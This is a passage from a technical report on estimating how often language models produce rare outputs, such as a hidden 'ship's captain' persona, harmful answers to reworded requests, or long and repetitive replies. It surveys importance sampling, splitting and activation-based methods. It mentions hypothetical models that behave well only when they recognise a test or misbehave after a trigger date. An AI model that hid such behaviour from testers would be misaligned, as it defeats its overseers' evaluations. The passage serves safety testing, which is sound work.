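These comparisons provide little evidence about the accuracy of very low estimates. The comparison on harmful requests left out every request for which 10,000 direct samples produced no harmful answer, so it tested the method only where direct sampling also worked. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the method put Phi-4's chance of a harmful answer at 5 in 10¹² and Qwen2.5-7B's at zero. A zero here means that no sampled answer from the proposal counted as harmful. Direct sampling can't check a figure as small as Phi-4's, and its accuracy depends entirely on whether the proposal covered the most likely ways for the model to comply.

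High estimates are easier to check. Angell and colleagues took the reworded requests with the highest estimates and sampled the original models directly. With 100 answers per request, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 when they used the worst rewording. (They also use these estimates to forecast the worst case over unseen requests.)

Yang and colleagues object that the method needs examples of the behaviour both to steer the model and to choose the settings, and that finding them can itself be a rare-event problem. A tester could get plenty of examples of the captain by asking the post-trained model to play one, but the model may not talk the same way when it plays a captain without being asked.

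### The base model as a proposal

The base model produces the captain in 2% of its answers to "Who am I talking to?" without steering. Using it as the proposal is this report's suggestion, and these studies did not test it. The nearest published idea is in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026), which lists smaller models and specially fine-tuned ones among the proposals that future work could try.

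This method is attractive because the tester may already have the data. The earlier comparison of the two models used 10,000 answers from the base model, 200 of them the captain's. Counting showed only that post-training had made him at least about 65 times rarer. By scoring those 200 answers under the post-trained model, the tester could estimate how much rarer. If the weights were equal, the 200 answers would determine his rate to within about 7%, even if it were one in a million.

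The two models don't need the same prompt, since q can be any distribution over answers. The base model can be given plain text while the post-trained model is given the question in its chat format. The models do need the same list of tokens, and the tester should score the same first 100 tokens under both, because base models and assistants end their answers differently.

Importance sampling works here only if the spread of the weights is small enough. With a spread of 0.2 per token over 100 tokens, the relative error from the same 10,000 answers would be about 50%, which is excellent for a rate this low. With a spread of 0.3, the error would be over 600% and the estimate would be worthless. Post-training changes a great deal, so the spread could easily be too large. The 200 scores would give a first idea of it, and computing them takes almost no compute.

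### Tilting the model towards a score

Dorman and colleagues avoid the product over tokens altogether. They sample from a tilted version of the model under test,

p_t(y) = p(y) × exp(t × f(y)) / Z(t)

where f(y) is a score for the answer, t is the strength of the tilt, and Z(t) makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the formula for the optimum of reward training with a KL penalty, with the score as the reward and t in place of 1/β. In principle, then, a tilt towards captains could undo what training did to him.

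The weight of an answer is p(y)/p_t(y) = Z(t) × exp(−t × f(y)). The model's own probabilities cancel, so two answers with the same score have the same weight regardless of length.

No one can sample from p_t token by token, because the score depends on the whole answer. Dorman and colleagues use a method from physics called transition path sampling. It starts from an ordinary answer, cuts it at a random point, and has the model rewrite everything after the cut. If the new version scores higher, it replaces the old one. If it scores lower, it does so only with probability

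exp(t × (new score − old score))

for answers of equal length. After many steps, the answers follow the tilted distribution. Z(t) is unknown, so they run the process at several strengths, starting near zero, and solve for all the Z values together from the combined samples. This requires neighbouring strengths to produce overlapping sets of answers.

The experiment used TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on simple children's stories. The prompt was the opening of a story about a rhinoceros, and the main score was a readability index, so the rare event was a children's story that is hard to read. Direct sampling produced about 4 million completions. With roughly the same number of generated tokens, the tilted runs reached probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling did and gave much narrower intervals in the tails.

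Some estimates for the rarest outcomes had not converged. A few changed by nearly 100% when Dorman and colleagues doubled the number of steps, and the researchers consider those accurate only to an order of magnitude. With strong tilts, the sampling also got stuck on repetitive text. Many of the highest-scoring stories repeated a syllable dozens of times, which the index counts as difficult prose, and a tilt towards nautical words could end in fifty repetitions of "Aye".

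For a yes-or-no event, tilting doesn't help until the process has found an example, because all other answers have the same score. Dorman and colleagues therefore recommend replacing the event with a graded score, such as a count of suggestive words. A tester could rate how much an answer sounds like a captain from 0 to 100, but the search will miss any captain whose answers get low ratings. Yang and colleagues tested this method on events whose probabilities they had verified independently, and report that it found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000. They were comparing it with their own method, but their explanation is reasonable: rewriting the end of an answer rarely produces a very different one.

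*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the model under test but reallocates computation among unfinished answers. A thousand answers start together, each with weight 1/1,000. At set points, a program groups the unfinished answers by how promising they look, then copies answers in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones, keeping each group's total weight the same. If ten of the thousand have begun to sound nautical, the program can turn them into 500 copies that share a weight of 0.01, and the model continues each copy separately.

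The estimate is unbiased however the program forms the groups, and the tester can reuse the same answers if the definition of the event changes. A proposal tuned to gruff captains lacks this flexibility if the tester later decides that polite ones also count. However, if none of the thousand answers begins to sound nautical, the program has nothing to copy.

### A proposal that misses part of the character

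Yang and colleagues call it under-coverage when a proposal gives too little probability to some of the ways an event can happen. The problem can be severe, as with the earlier captain whose polite answers earned the full reward. Those answers were only 1% of his answers in the base model, but they accounted for nearly all of his 1-in-5,000 rate after training.

If the tester samples 1,000 answers using the base model as the proposal, about 20 will be the captain's, and there is an 82% chance that all of those are gruff. If they are, the estimate is about 9 in 10 million, because each gruff answer has a weight of only about 0.00005. The true rate is more than 200 times higher.

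A common check would not catch this. The effective sample size of a set of weights is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

and it estimates how many equally weighted answers the sample is worth. If one of 50 captains has 1,000 times the weight of each of the others, the effective sample size is about 1.1, a clear warning that one answer determines the result. But in the polite-captain example, all 20 weights are equal, and the effective sample size is a perfect 20. The check covers only the answers that turned up.

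To find what is missing, the tester has to look beyond the proposal's own answers, starting with direct sampling from the post-trained model. If a captain appears in 1 in 5,000 answers, a sample of ten thousand has an 86% chance of including at least one, and even one would contradict an estimate of 9 in 10 million. A second proposal built differently, say from a prompt that asks for a courteous captain, would also expose the gap. If the two proposals' estimates differ by more than their errors allow, the higher one is usually more credible, once a person has checked the answers with the largest weights.

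The tester can also run the comparison in reverse, starting with captains that the post-trained model wrote, perhaps at a seafaring prompt where the captain is more common. The tester then scores them at the original prompt under both models. Some will have much larger weights than any captain the proposal wrote, and these are the kind the proposal is missing.

Finally, a tester can try the whole procedure on events with known probabilities. Yang and colleagues did this for more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with 2.6 billion parameters. Their proposal is a copy of the model trained to make the event more likely, with a penalty that adjusts to the effective sample size and keeps the copy from moving too far from the original. The training needs no examples of the event, only a smoother signal. For events rarer than one in 10 million on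 GPT-2, estimates from 128 answers were within a factor of about 16 of the true value in 95% of runs, on average. That is impressive for such small probabilities, but many of the events were as simple as the presence of particular tokens. A character can appear in many more ways, and the proposal could miss some of them.

The estimate ŝ is never negative and its average is the true rate s, so it can exceed 20 times s in at most 5% of runs. A twentieth of the estimate is therefore a valid 95% lower limit, however poor the proposal, provided that the tester fixed the proposal in advance and the judge made no false positives. For example, an estimate of one in a million gives a lower limit of one in 20 million, which would refute a claim that the captain's rate is below one in 100 million. No similar rule gives an upper limit, because the proposal may have missed nearly all of the captain's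 probability. If the estimate is tiny or zero, the only upper limit that doesn't depend on the proposal is the one from direct sampling, about 3/N.

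## Estimating how often rare prompts bring the character out

The ship's captain may never answer "Who am I talking to?" and still appear when a prompt contains the right combination of words. If only one prompt in a million has that combination, the tester has to find a rare prompt as well as a rare answer. Wu and Hilton, who presented their work at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, call this problem low probability estimation. Given a model M, a distribution D over inputs and a yes-or-no test C of the output, the task is to estimate

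Pr_{x ~ D}[C(M(x)) = 1]

when the event is too rare to turn up in random samples. In their tests, M(x) is the model's most probable next token, so all the randomness comes from D, and C checks whether that token is a chosen target, such as "Aye".

The choice of prompt distribution D matters as much as the method. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of Wu and Hilton's work there, suggests a distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input a model could meet in use. Even a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would then have a small chance of being caught. But a wide distribution makes each prompt extremely improbable. If a prompt x brings the character out, the total probability of the captain appearing is at least D(x), so an estimate can rule x out only if it is below D(x). For 20 tokens drawn uniformly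 from a vocabulary of 50,000, D(x) is about 1 in 10⁹⁴. Estimates near one in a billion can therefore limit how common such prompts are, but they can't rule out any particular one.

### Two ways to search for inputs

Both of Wu and Hilton's search methods apply importance sampling to inputs instead of answers. Here p is the original distribution over inputs, and q is a proposal distribution that makes the target more likely.

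Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) adjusts each position in the input separately. It uses the gradient, which approximates how much the target's score would change if a given token stood at a given position. Averaging the gradient over many inputs gives a value sᵢ(v) for token v at position i, and the new probabilities are

qᵢ(v) ∝ pᵢ(v) × exp(sᵢ(v)/T)

with T controlling how strongly the method favours helpful tokens. The inputs in the average come from q itself, so the method has to alternate between sampling inputs and updating the probabilities.

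Suppose "Aye" becomes the model's top token whenever at least three of an input's ten words are nautical, and each word has a 1% chance of being nautical. About 1 in 8,800 inputs then produces "Aye". If nautical words have an average gradient of 3, all others have 0, and T = 1, ITGIS multiplies the odds of a nautical word by e³, or about 20. Each word now has a 17% chance of being nautical, and 23% of inputs produce "Aye".

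ITGIS fails when the effect depends on a combination of tokens. In ARC's example, the target's score is high only when the last two tokens are the same. If all tokens are equally likely, no token raises the score more than any other on average, so ITGIS leaves the distribution unchanged.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole input instead:

q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(M_t(x)/T)

where M_t(x) is the score that the model gives the target token t. Dorman and colleagues tilted answers towards a score in the same way. Nobody can sample this q one position at a time, so MHIS takes a random walk through inputs:

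1. Start with an input from the original distribution.
2. Choose a position at random and compute the gradient there.
3. Draw a replacement token, favouring those that the gradient predicts will raise the target's score.
4. Run the model on the edited input, then accept or reject the edit.

The acceptance rule corrects for edits that are more likely to be proposed in one direction than in the other, so in the long run the walk visits inputs in proportion to q(x). In the example with matching tokens, once the walk reaches a pair, later steps can preserve it. But successive inputs differ by at most one token, so a thousand steps give much less information than a thousand independent inputs.

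### What the searches found, and what they missed

Wu and Hilton tested the methods on transformers (the standard design for language models) with 1, 2 and 4 layers. They used eight input distributions, including strings of hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code, and random English words. For each distribution and model, they chose 256 target tokens at random from those with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, except that the hexadecimal distribution had only 159 such tokens on the 2-layer model and 135 on the 4-layer model.

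The true probabilities came from 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs, while each method had a budget of about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. With that budget, direct sampling has a 48% chance of producing a target with probability 10⁻⁵ at least once, but only a 0.007% chance for one with probability 10⁻⁹.

ITGIS was more accurate on the 1-layer model and MHIS on the 4-layer model, while the two were almost equally accurate on the 2-layer model. ARC attributes this to interactions between tokens, which matter more in larger models. Both methods were more accurate than two alternatives that extrapolate from the model's internal activations without finding an example.

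The scoring makes these results look more useful than they would be to a tester. If r is the true probability divided by the estimate, the penalty is

r − ln(r) − 1

(ARC's summary inverts the ratio.) An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and an estimate of zero has an infinite loss. Because the methods often returned zero, Wu and Hilton transformed each estimate x into ax^c + b before scoring it, and chose a, b and c using the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody outside a benchmark has those probabilities. Without them, a tester looking for the captain could not fit the transformation to correct an estimate of zero.

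Parulekar and Liu used the same models and input distributions, but with a penalty that stays finite when the estimate is zero. They found that ITGIS and MHIS often returned zero for the rarest targets. These zeros were all wrong, because each target had appeared in the 4.3 billion reference samples. As with importance sampling over answers, a zero means only that the search found nothing, and it sets no upper limit on the probability.

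The reference values for the rarest targets are rough. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ should appear about four times in 2³² samples, which gives a relative error of about 48%. This error is too small to explain the zeros, but it makes fine comparisons between methods unreliable for these targets.

Cao, Betancourt and colleagues, in *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, sped up MHIS by adding a quick gradient test that discards poor edits before the model runs on them. This cut running time on the 1-layer model by 16.4%, with similar accuracy. On GPT-2, which is larger than the benchmark models but tiny by current standards, both versions gave estimates that were far from the true values and tended to be too low. Cao and colleagues suspect that, with 2¹⁶ calls, the walk rarely reached inputs that produce the target. If so, speeding up the walk this way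 helps only a little.

Sometimes we can estimate the probability of an output even though no feasible search would find an input that produces it. ARC's example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit string designed so that nobody can work backwards from it to the input. Treating the output as random gives an estimate of 1 in 2²⁵⁶ for the probability of any chosen hash.

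### Learning which prompts fail

The search becomes easier when prompts have a known structure. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied wrong answers to school mathematics problems built from templates. Each template has blanks for names and numbers and can produce roughly 100,000 problems. The model answers each problem several times, and the result counts as a failure if the majority vote is wrong or tied.

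The mistakes clustered on a few values. In a template about juggling, 82% of the errors by gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In another template, 86% of the errors by Qwen2.5-Math-7B occurred when the number of cups of water in a ratio was 1. The model often added an unnecessary conversion from cups to teaspoons.

Kim and colleagues learn these clusters with the cross-entropy method, which Angell and colleagues used to choose settings for a steered model. The method starts with every value of each blank equally likely and samples a batch of problems. It then raises the probability of values that appear in the failures, counting each failure in proportion to its importance weight. After ten rounds, it mixes some of the original distribution back in, as Angell and colleagues did, and estimates the failure rate by importance sampling.

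At best, the method needed 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling for an equally narrow confidence interval. This was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template with a vote among 16 answers. With a vote among four, the gain on the same template almost vanished, at 1.06. Most gains across the study were between 1 and 20. (To make repeated trials affordable, the experiments drew from a stored pool of answers instead of running the models afresh each time.)

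A tester could build a similar template for the captain, with blanks for the user's job, the place and the subject. The judge could read whole answers, so the event wouldn't have to be a single token. But a majority vote would be a mistake. If the captain appears in 10% of the answers to a prompt, the chance that he appears in at least half of 16 answers is about 1 in 16,000, so a vote would almost always miss him. Kim and colleagues warn, however, that their method may work less well without voting, because occasional failures are less concentrated.

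The method also changes each blank separately, so it can miss combinations, much as ITGIS does. A more basic problem is that it needs some failures to learn from. When a round contains none, the sampling distribution stays the same. If the captain's average rate over the template is one in a million, ten rounds of 100,000 prompts would produce him once on average, no better than direct sampling. For models with no failures in a million evaluations, Kim and colleagues report an upper limit of 5.3 in a million and make no claim that the rate is zero. (The limit is higher than the 3 in a million from the rule of three because it comes from a two-sided 99% interval.)

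### Splitting one rare event into common steps

Splitting can start before anyone has seen the captain. It needs a score that rises as an answer comes closer to being his. If L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K are increasing levels of that score, and only the captain reaches the last one, then

P(captain) = P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂ | score ≥ L₁) × … × P(score ≥ L_K | score ≥ L_{K−1})

A probability of one in a million can be the product of six probabilities of one in ten. Suppose a judge rates each answer from 0 to 100 for how much it sounds like the captain. The tester draws 1,000 prompts, runs the model on each, and keeps the 100 prompts with the highest-rated answers, which may be merely curt. The lowest rating among those 100 answers becomes the first level.

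The tester then makes small random changes to the 100 prompts to produce 900 more. If a change takes the answer's rating below the level, the tester rejects it and keeps the old prompt in its place. The changes also have to follow the original distribution, so that the new group is a fair sample of prompts that pass the first level. The best tenth of this group, whose answers might mention the weather at sea, sets the second level. In later groups the speaker might use sailors' slang, then talk about a ship, then claim to command it. By the sixth group, one answer in ten comes from a captain who also insists that he is human.

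The six groups require 1,000 + 5 × 900 = 5,500 model runs. If the prompts in each group were independent, each factor would have a relative error of about 9.5%, and the product would have a relative error of about 23%. Direct sampling would need about 19 million runs to reach the same error. The actual error of splitting is larger because the altered prompts resemble the ones they came from.

Splitting, like tilting, needs prompts that bring out the captain to varying degrees. If every prompt produces either the ordinary assistant or the complete captain, the tester can't pick out a best tenth to keep, and the method is no better than sampling at random. A misleading score can be worse, because it may steer the search towards prompts in which novelists describe ships, when only some string of nonsense that the search never approaches would bring out the captain.

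Splitting is an old technique for simulating rare physical events, and ARC notes that researchers had already applied it to image classifiers. ARC also points out that splitting still has to find positive examples eventually. ITGIS and MHIS have the same requirement, but splitting can use near misses to guide its search.

### RARETRAP

RARETRAP, which Eshra and colleagues released in September 2026, applies splitting to prompts for models that the tester can use only by sending text and reading the reply. Small changes to text are hard to define, so RARETRAP makes small changes to a list of 200 random numbers instead. A second, usually small model, called the surrogate, represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. A fixed transformation turns the 200 numbers into 40 points in the surrogate's embedding space, and replacing each point with the nearest token gives a prompt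 of 40 tokens. Changing the 200 numbers slightly changes some of the tokens. The numbers are drawn from bell curves, which determine how probable each prompt is.

The study measured two behaviours with a natural scale, replies of at least 20,000 tokens and extreme repetition. It scored repetition by the share of distinct two-, three- and four-token sequences in the reply. Eshra and colleagues tested ten open-weight models on both behaviours, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on length alone.

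The paper reports results from as few as 200 evaluations, but only in cases where the behaviour wasn't rare. RARETRAP first tries 200 prompts and stops if at least 20 of them succeed, and 16 of the 40 tests on open-weight models ended there. Phi-4-reasoning, for example, passed 20,000 tokens on all 200 prompts. The other tests took between 1,900 and 3,700 evaluations. The lowest estimate, about 2.3 in 10,000, was for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, with a lower limit of 6,000 tokens. It took 3,700 evaluations, in which direct sampling would have found less than one example on average. RARETRAP therefore needed substantially fewer evaluations than direct sampling would, but the estimated probability is still more than 200 times higher than one in a million.

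Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with direct sampling in four cases, and in each the average of five runs was inside the 95% interval from direct sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these comparisons cover. They also warn that ties in the score can bias the estimate. For example, if 300 of 1,000 replies reach a level meant to admit 100, multiplying by one tenth instead of three tenths makes that factor three times too small. A judge who rates most answers 0 would produce many ties.

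The results depend heavily on the surrogate. For one 9-billion-parameter Nemotron model, the estimated probability of a very long reply was 54.5% when the model's own embeddings generated the prompts and 0.93% when Qwen3-0.6B's did. Many of the prompts are also unlike anything a person would send. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of them before Claude Sonnet 4.6 could reply. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the figures as comparisons between models under fixed conditions, not as rates in deployment.

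### From a token to a character

ARC acknowledges that a developer worried about one particular token could just block it. For more complicated events, ARC suggests using a second model as a judge, which a test for the captain needs anyway. But ITGIS and MHIS need a gradient from the score back to the prompt, and the gradient can't pass through an answer made of discrete tokens. Splitting needs only the judge's ratings, so it is easier to adapt to this test.

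Greedy decoding can hide a character that sampling reveals, so a test for the captain would also have to sample answers. A splitting method would then treat each prompt and its sampled answer as a pair, and sample a new answer whenever it changes the prompt.

The prompts in these tests are the hardest part to apply to a character. Wu and Hilton draw each token independently. If every position uses the same word list, a sensible question of ten different words is as likely as each of the other 3.6 million orderings of those words. Nearly all the prompts drawn are therefore nonsense, and a captain who answers only well-formed questions about the sea would almost never appear. ARC proposes using a generative model to write the inputs. A model trained on real user messages could do this for the captain, and rewriting the end of a message could provide the small change that splitting requires.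 If he appeared in response to one such message in a million, the search would need about six levels, two more than RARETRAP used in its longest runs, and a judge that could recognise partial progress at each level.

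## Estimating from activations instead of finding examples

A tester learns almost nothing from a search over prompts if none of them produces "Aye". But the activations at each prompt show how close the model came to producing "Aye". A tester can therefore run the model on ordinary prompts, fit a probability distribution to the activations, and calculate how much of that distribution lies where the model would produce "Aye". Wu and Hilton call this activation extrapolation. They tested it on the same benchmark as their searches, in which the model produces the token with the highest score.

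### Fitting a bell curve to the gap

The simplest version, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), records one number per prompt, the gap between the target token's score and the highest score of any other token. The gap is positive when "Aye" has the highest score and negative when another token does. GLD computes the mean and standard deviation of the gaps, assumes they follow a bell curve, and finds the area under the curve above zero.

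Suppose the mean gap is −12 and the standard deviation is 2.5. Zero is then 12/2.5 = 4.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the area beyond that point is

1 − Φ(4.8) ≈ 7.9 × 10⁻⁷

or about 8 in 10 million, where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. If the gaps really follow a bell curve, 10,000 prompts are enough to estimate this probability with an error of about 18%. Direct sampling with the same prompts would almost certainly never produce "Aye".

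The result depends heavily on the assumed shape. Student-t distributions look like a bell curve in the middle, but their tails shrink more slowly, especially when a parameter called the degrees of freedom is small. With the same mean and standard deviation, they give very different answers:

| Assumed shape of the gaps | Chance that "Aye" wins |
|---|---|
| Bell curve | 8 in 10 million |
| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | 1.6 in 10,000 |
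| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | 8 in 10,000 |

The last answer is a thousand times the first. A tester could rule it out here by counting, because if it were correct, 10,000 prompts would produce "Aye" about eight times. Counting can't rule out a small, unusual group of prompts. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 contains a phrase that raises the average gap to zero, so that "Aye" wins for half of those prompts. This adds 5 in a million to the probability, making the true figure about seven times the bell-curve estimate. There is a 90% chance that none of the tester's 10,000 prompts contains the phrase, in which case the fit shows no sign of it.

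ARC also had trouble with the tails in practice. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this work, Hilton (2025) recalls that ARC first tried modelling the scores with bell curves and found that the middle of the distribution predicted its tails poorly. In the benchmark, GLD used a slightly different formula with four parameters fitted to the true probabilities. Even with that help, it was barely more accurate than giving the same number for every target.

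### Recombining ordinary activations

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) makes no assumption about the shape of the tails. It builds new activations out of pieces of real ones. The activations in question are the list v of numbers that the last layer turns into token scores, 512 of them in the benchmark models. The method has five steps:

1. Run the model on n ordinary prompts and record v for each.
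2. Whiten the results by computing u = A⁻¹(v − μ), where μ is the average of v and A is a matrix chosen so that AAᵀ equals the covariance matrix of v. Every direction now has a variance of 1, and perpendicular directions are uncorrelated.
3. Find the point closest to the average at which the target token would win, and take the direction from the average to that point.
4. Split each u into a part a along this direction and a part b that contains everything else.
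5. Combine every a with every b, and report the share of the n² combinations in which the target wins.

With n = 65,536 there are about 4.3 billion combinations, as many as the real prompts that Wu and Hilton ran to find the true probabilities. The program can count the combinations where the target wins without checking each one, because for any given b, the values of a that make the target win form a single interval. It can sort the a values once, then count how many fall inside the interval for each b.

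Suppose "Aye" wins only when a prompt is about the sea and asks who is speaking. Let a carry the first feature and b the second, with each present in one prompt in 1,000. About 66 of the 65,536 prompts have each feature, but probably none has both. Recombination gives 66 × 66, or about 4,300, winning pairs out of 4.3 billion, or one in a million, which is correct if the two features are independent.

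The gain is greatest when a and b contribute equally. Wu and Hilton show that, in an idealised case with two bell curves, estimating the probability p of an event then takes about p^(−1/2) samples, compared with 1/p for direct sampling. For a probability of one in 100 million, that is 10,000 samples instead of 100 million. If b counts twice as much as a, QLD needs about 28,000. If only one of them matters, recombining does not reduce the number of samples needed.

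Whitening makes a and b uncorrelated but not necessarily independent. If the two features in the example never occur in the same prompt, "Aye" can never be the top token. The features' correlation would then be about −0.001, too small to detect in 65,536 samples. QLD would still combine sea prompts with questions about the speaker and estimate the probability of "Aye" at one in a million, when it is actually zero.

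Wu and Hilton found that QLD improved with many more samples but levelled off while still less accurate than importance sampling. They attribute this to the independence assumption, because an unequal split between a and b would matter less as the sample grew.

### Splitting without prompts

Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to the activations themselves. Their method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), starts with 2,000 whitened activations from ordinary prompts and ranks them by the gap in score between "Aye" and the highest-scoring alternative. Each round keeps the top 40% and uses the lowest gap among them as the next level. It then copies them until there are 2,000 again and changes the copies at random. Reaching a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 rounds.

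Each change has the form

u′ = u + h∇log π(u) + √(2h) ξ

where π is a probability distribution fitted to ordinary activations, h is the step size and ξ is random noise. The middle term pulls the copy back towards typical activations. The program rejects a change if it takes the gap below the current level, and accepts or rejects the others by a rule that keeps the copies distributed according to π. It makes 900 attempts per copy in each round. Because it changes activations instead of text, the method never has to find a prompt that produces "Aye".

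Its answer depends on π, for which Parulekar and Liu chose a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom for each coordinate. They tested this choice on 12 targets for each of three kinds of prompt, and counted the estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low. For strings of hexadecimal characters, 11 of the 12 estimates were that low with a normal distribution, 6 with 10 degrees of freedom, 1 with 5, and none with 3. The difference between 11 and 1 is too large to be due to chance. The choice made little difference for the other two kinds of prompt.

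GA-AMLS also treats the whitened coordinates as independent. When Parulekar and Liu replaced π with a version in which coordinates tend to be extreme together, the one remaining failure disappeared. They think a poor fit in the tails explains the worst underestimates better than too few random changes do.

### Why the ranking flips

In Wu and Hilton's scoring, importance sampling did best, followed by QLD and then GLD. On the 4-layer model, the average losses were 1.48 and 1.92 for the two importance sampling searches, 2.16 for QLD, 2.48 for GLD, and 2.62 for giving the same number every time. But the scoring included an adjustment fitted to the true probabilities. This compensated for the searches' many zero estimates, and it would also correct a method that always overestimated by the same factor.

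Parulekar and Liu score the estimates without adjusting them. If q is the true probability and p the estimate, the loss is

∫ from q to p of (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt

where α controls how much worse it is to be too low than too high. The small constant ε (not the resolution of a test here) keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. They also rescale the loss so that the same relative error costs about the same for every target. At α = 1.5 the loss is symmetric, and at α = 2 with ε = 0 it is the loss that Wu and Hilton used. Leaving out ε, the costs are:

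| Error in the estimate | Loss at α = 1.5 | Loss at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |

The average losses over all eight kinds of prompt were:

| Method | 1, 2 and 4 layers, α = 1.5 | 1, 2 and 4 layers, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GA-AMLS | 17, 51, 28 | 670, 20,500, 4,500 |
| QLD | 67, 54, 47 | 8, 2,000, 860 |
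| ITGIS | 225, 443, 707 | 84,000, 338,000, 538,000 |
| MHIS | 456, 453, 380 | 312,000, 285,000, 279,000 |

QLD usually overestimates, especially for the rarest targets. GA-AMLS is closer to the truth on average, but its errors vary more and some of its estimates are far too low. At α = 2, one estimate that is 1,000 times too low is penalized as much as 168 estimates that are 1,000 times too high, so a few severe underestimates are enough to rank GA-AMLS below QLD. The two searches rank last under both settings because they so often return zero.

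Neither of the leading methods is accurate. At α = 1.5, a method that missed every target by a factor of 110 would have a loss of about 17, and one that missed every target by a factor of about 1,300 would have a loss of 67. A tester worried about a dangerous character may prefer estimates that are too high, but the larger error could make a one-in-a-billion character look like a one-in-a-million one.

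GA-AMLS's lead at α = 1.5 is also less certain than it appears in the table. Some of the reference probabilities were estimated from only a handful of appearances in 4.3 billion prompts. When Parulekar and Liu removed these targets, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD on every model, although it kept its advantage on rare targets with reasonably reliable reference probabilities. It also takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD for each target.

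### Events that no search can find

Importance sampling did best in Wu and Hilton's comparison. ARC's reason for working with activations anyway is that sometimes no search can find an example but the probability is easy to estimate. One such case is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. About one input in 2²⁰, or a million, gives a hash that begins with 20 zero bits, and anyone can find one by trying a few million inputs. About one in 2¹⁰⁰ gives a hash that begins with 100 zero bits. Finding such an input is infeasible, but the probability is just as easy to estimate, because the estimate comes from how the function scrambles its input.

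The example also shows that such an estimate is of little use for telling whether an output is absent. Suppose the inputs are all the 256-bit strings, so there are as many inputs as possible hashes. If the function behaves like a random one, each hash has a 37% chance of not being produced by any input. The estimate is 1 in 2²⁵⁶ for every hash, whether or not any input produces it.

Hilton gives an example closer to a hidden character. A model infers from every input whether the year is 2032 yet, behaves well if it isn't, and behaves very differently if it is. A tester who changes the dates on some newspaper articles may fail to trigger the bad behaviour, because the model could detect other inconsistencies, such as the wrong president. But the model might contain three neurons that each detect one clue, and the tester might be able to see that the bad behaviour occurs when all three fire.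 The tester could then randomise names and other details in the articles and estimate how often the three neurons fire together, without ever writing an article that triggers the behaviour.

QLD falls far short of this because it uses only the inputs to the last layer and doesn't trace how earlier layers produced them. Hilton says the methods ARC hopes for would use the earlier layers much more.

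### Estimates without any samples

In May 2026, ARC published a result that does follow the calculation through every layer, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) are simple networks in which each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed function to every number. In the paper, this function was usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights were random and the inputs came from a bell curve.

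Estimating an average may not require samples. For example, if the input to a single ReLU follows a standard normal distribution, the ReLU's average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006.

For a whole network, the method tracks the distribution of the activations from layer to layer. It describes each distribution by its cumulants, which are the means, the variances and covariances, and higher-order numbers that measure how far the distribution is from a bell curve. The effect of a weight matrix on the cumulants is easy to calculate exactly. The method approximates the effect of ReLU by expanding the function as a series and dropping the later terms. Tracking higher-order cumulants takes more computation but gives a smaller error in wide networks.

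The proof covers networks of fixed depth whose functions are polynomials. For a sufficiently small target error, the method reduces the computation needed, compared with sampling, by a factor proportional to n, the number of values in each layer. In experiments with n = 256, its best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four.

Its most striking results were on rare events, defined as a number near the end of the network exceeding 3. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, the method's relative error stayed below 30% down to probabilities of about 2 in a million, and it remained more accurate than all the alternatives tested down to nearly 2 in 100 million. At those probabilities, 5,695 samples would almost always contain no example.

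Unlike these networks, a language model has trained weights, takes prompts that don't follow a formula, and writes one token at a time. The method also gets worse as networks get deeper, and on networks with eight hidden layers its most detailed version did worse than sampling. When Wu and colleagues used the estimates to train a small network to imitate another, training worked but was slightly less efficient than the usual method, perhaps because the weights were no longer random. They suggest separating trained weights into a structured part and a random part, but leave this to future work.

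### A critic from inside the project

*Low Probability Estimation*, a LessWrong post by a former ARC researcher, argues against the whole approach. Its first objection concerns real prompts. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and that each property appears in 2 prompts per 10,000. If the properties are independent, all three occur together in 8 prompts per trillion. If they always occur together, they do so in 2 prompts per 10,000, which is 25 million times as often. The correlation depends on what people write, and the model's weights may not contain that information.

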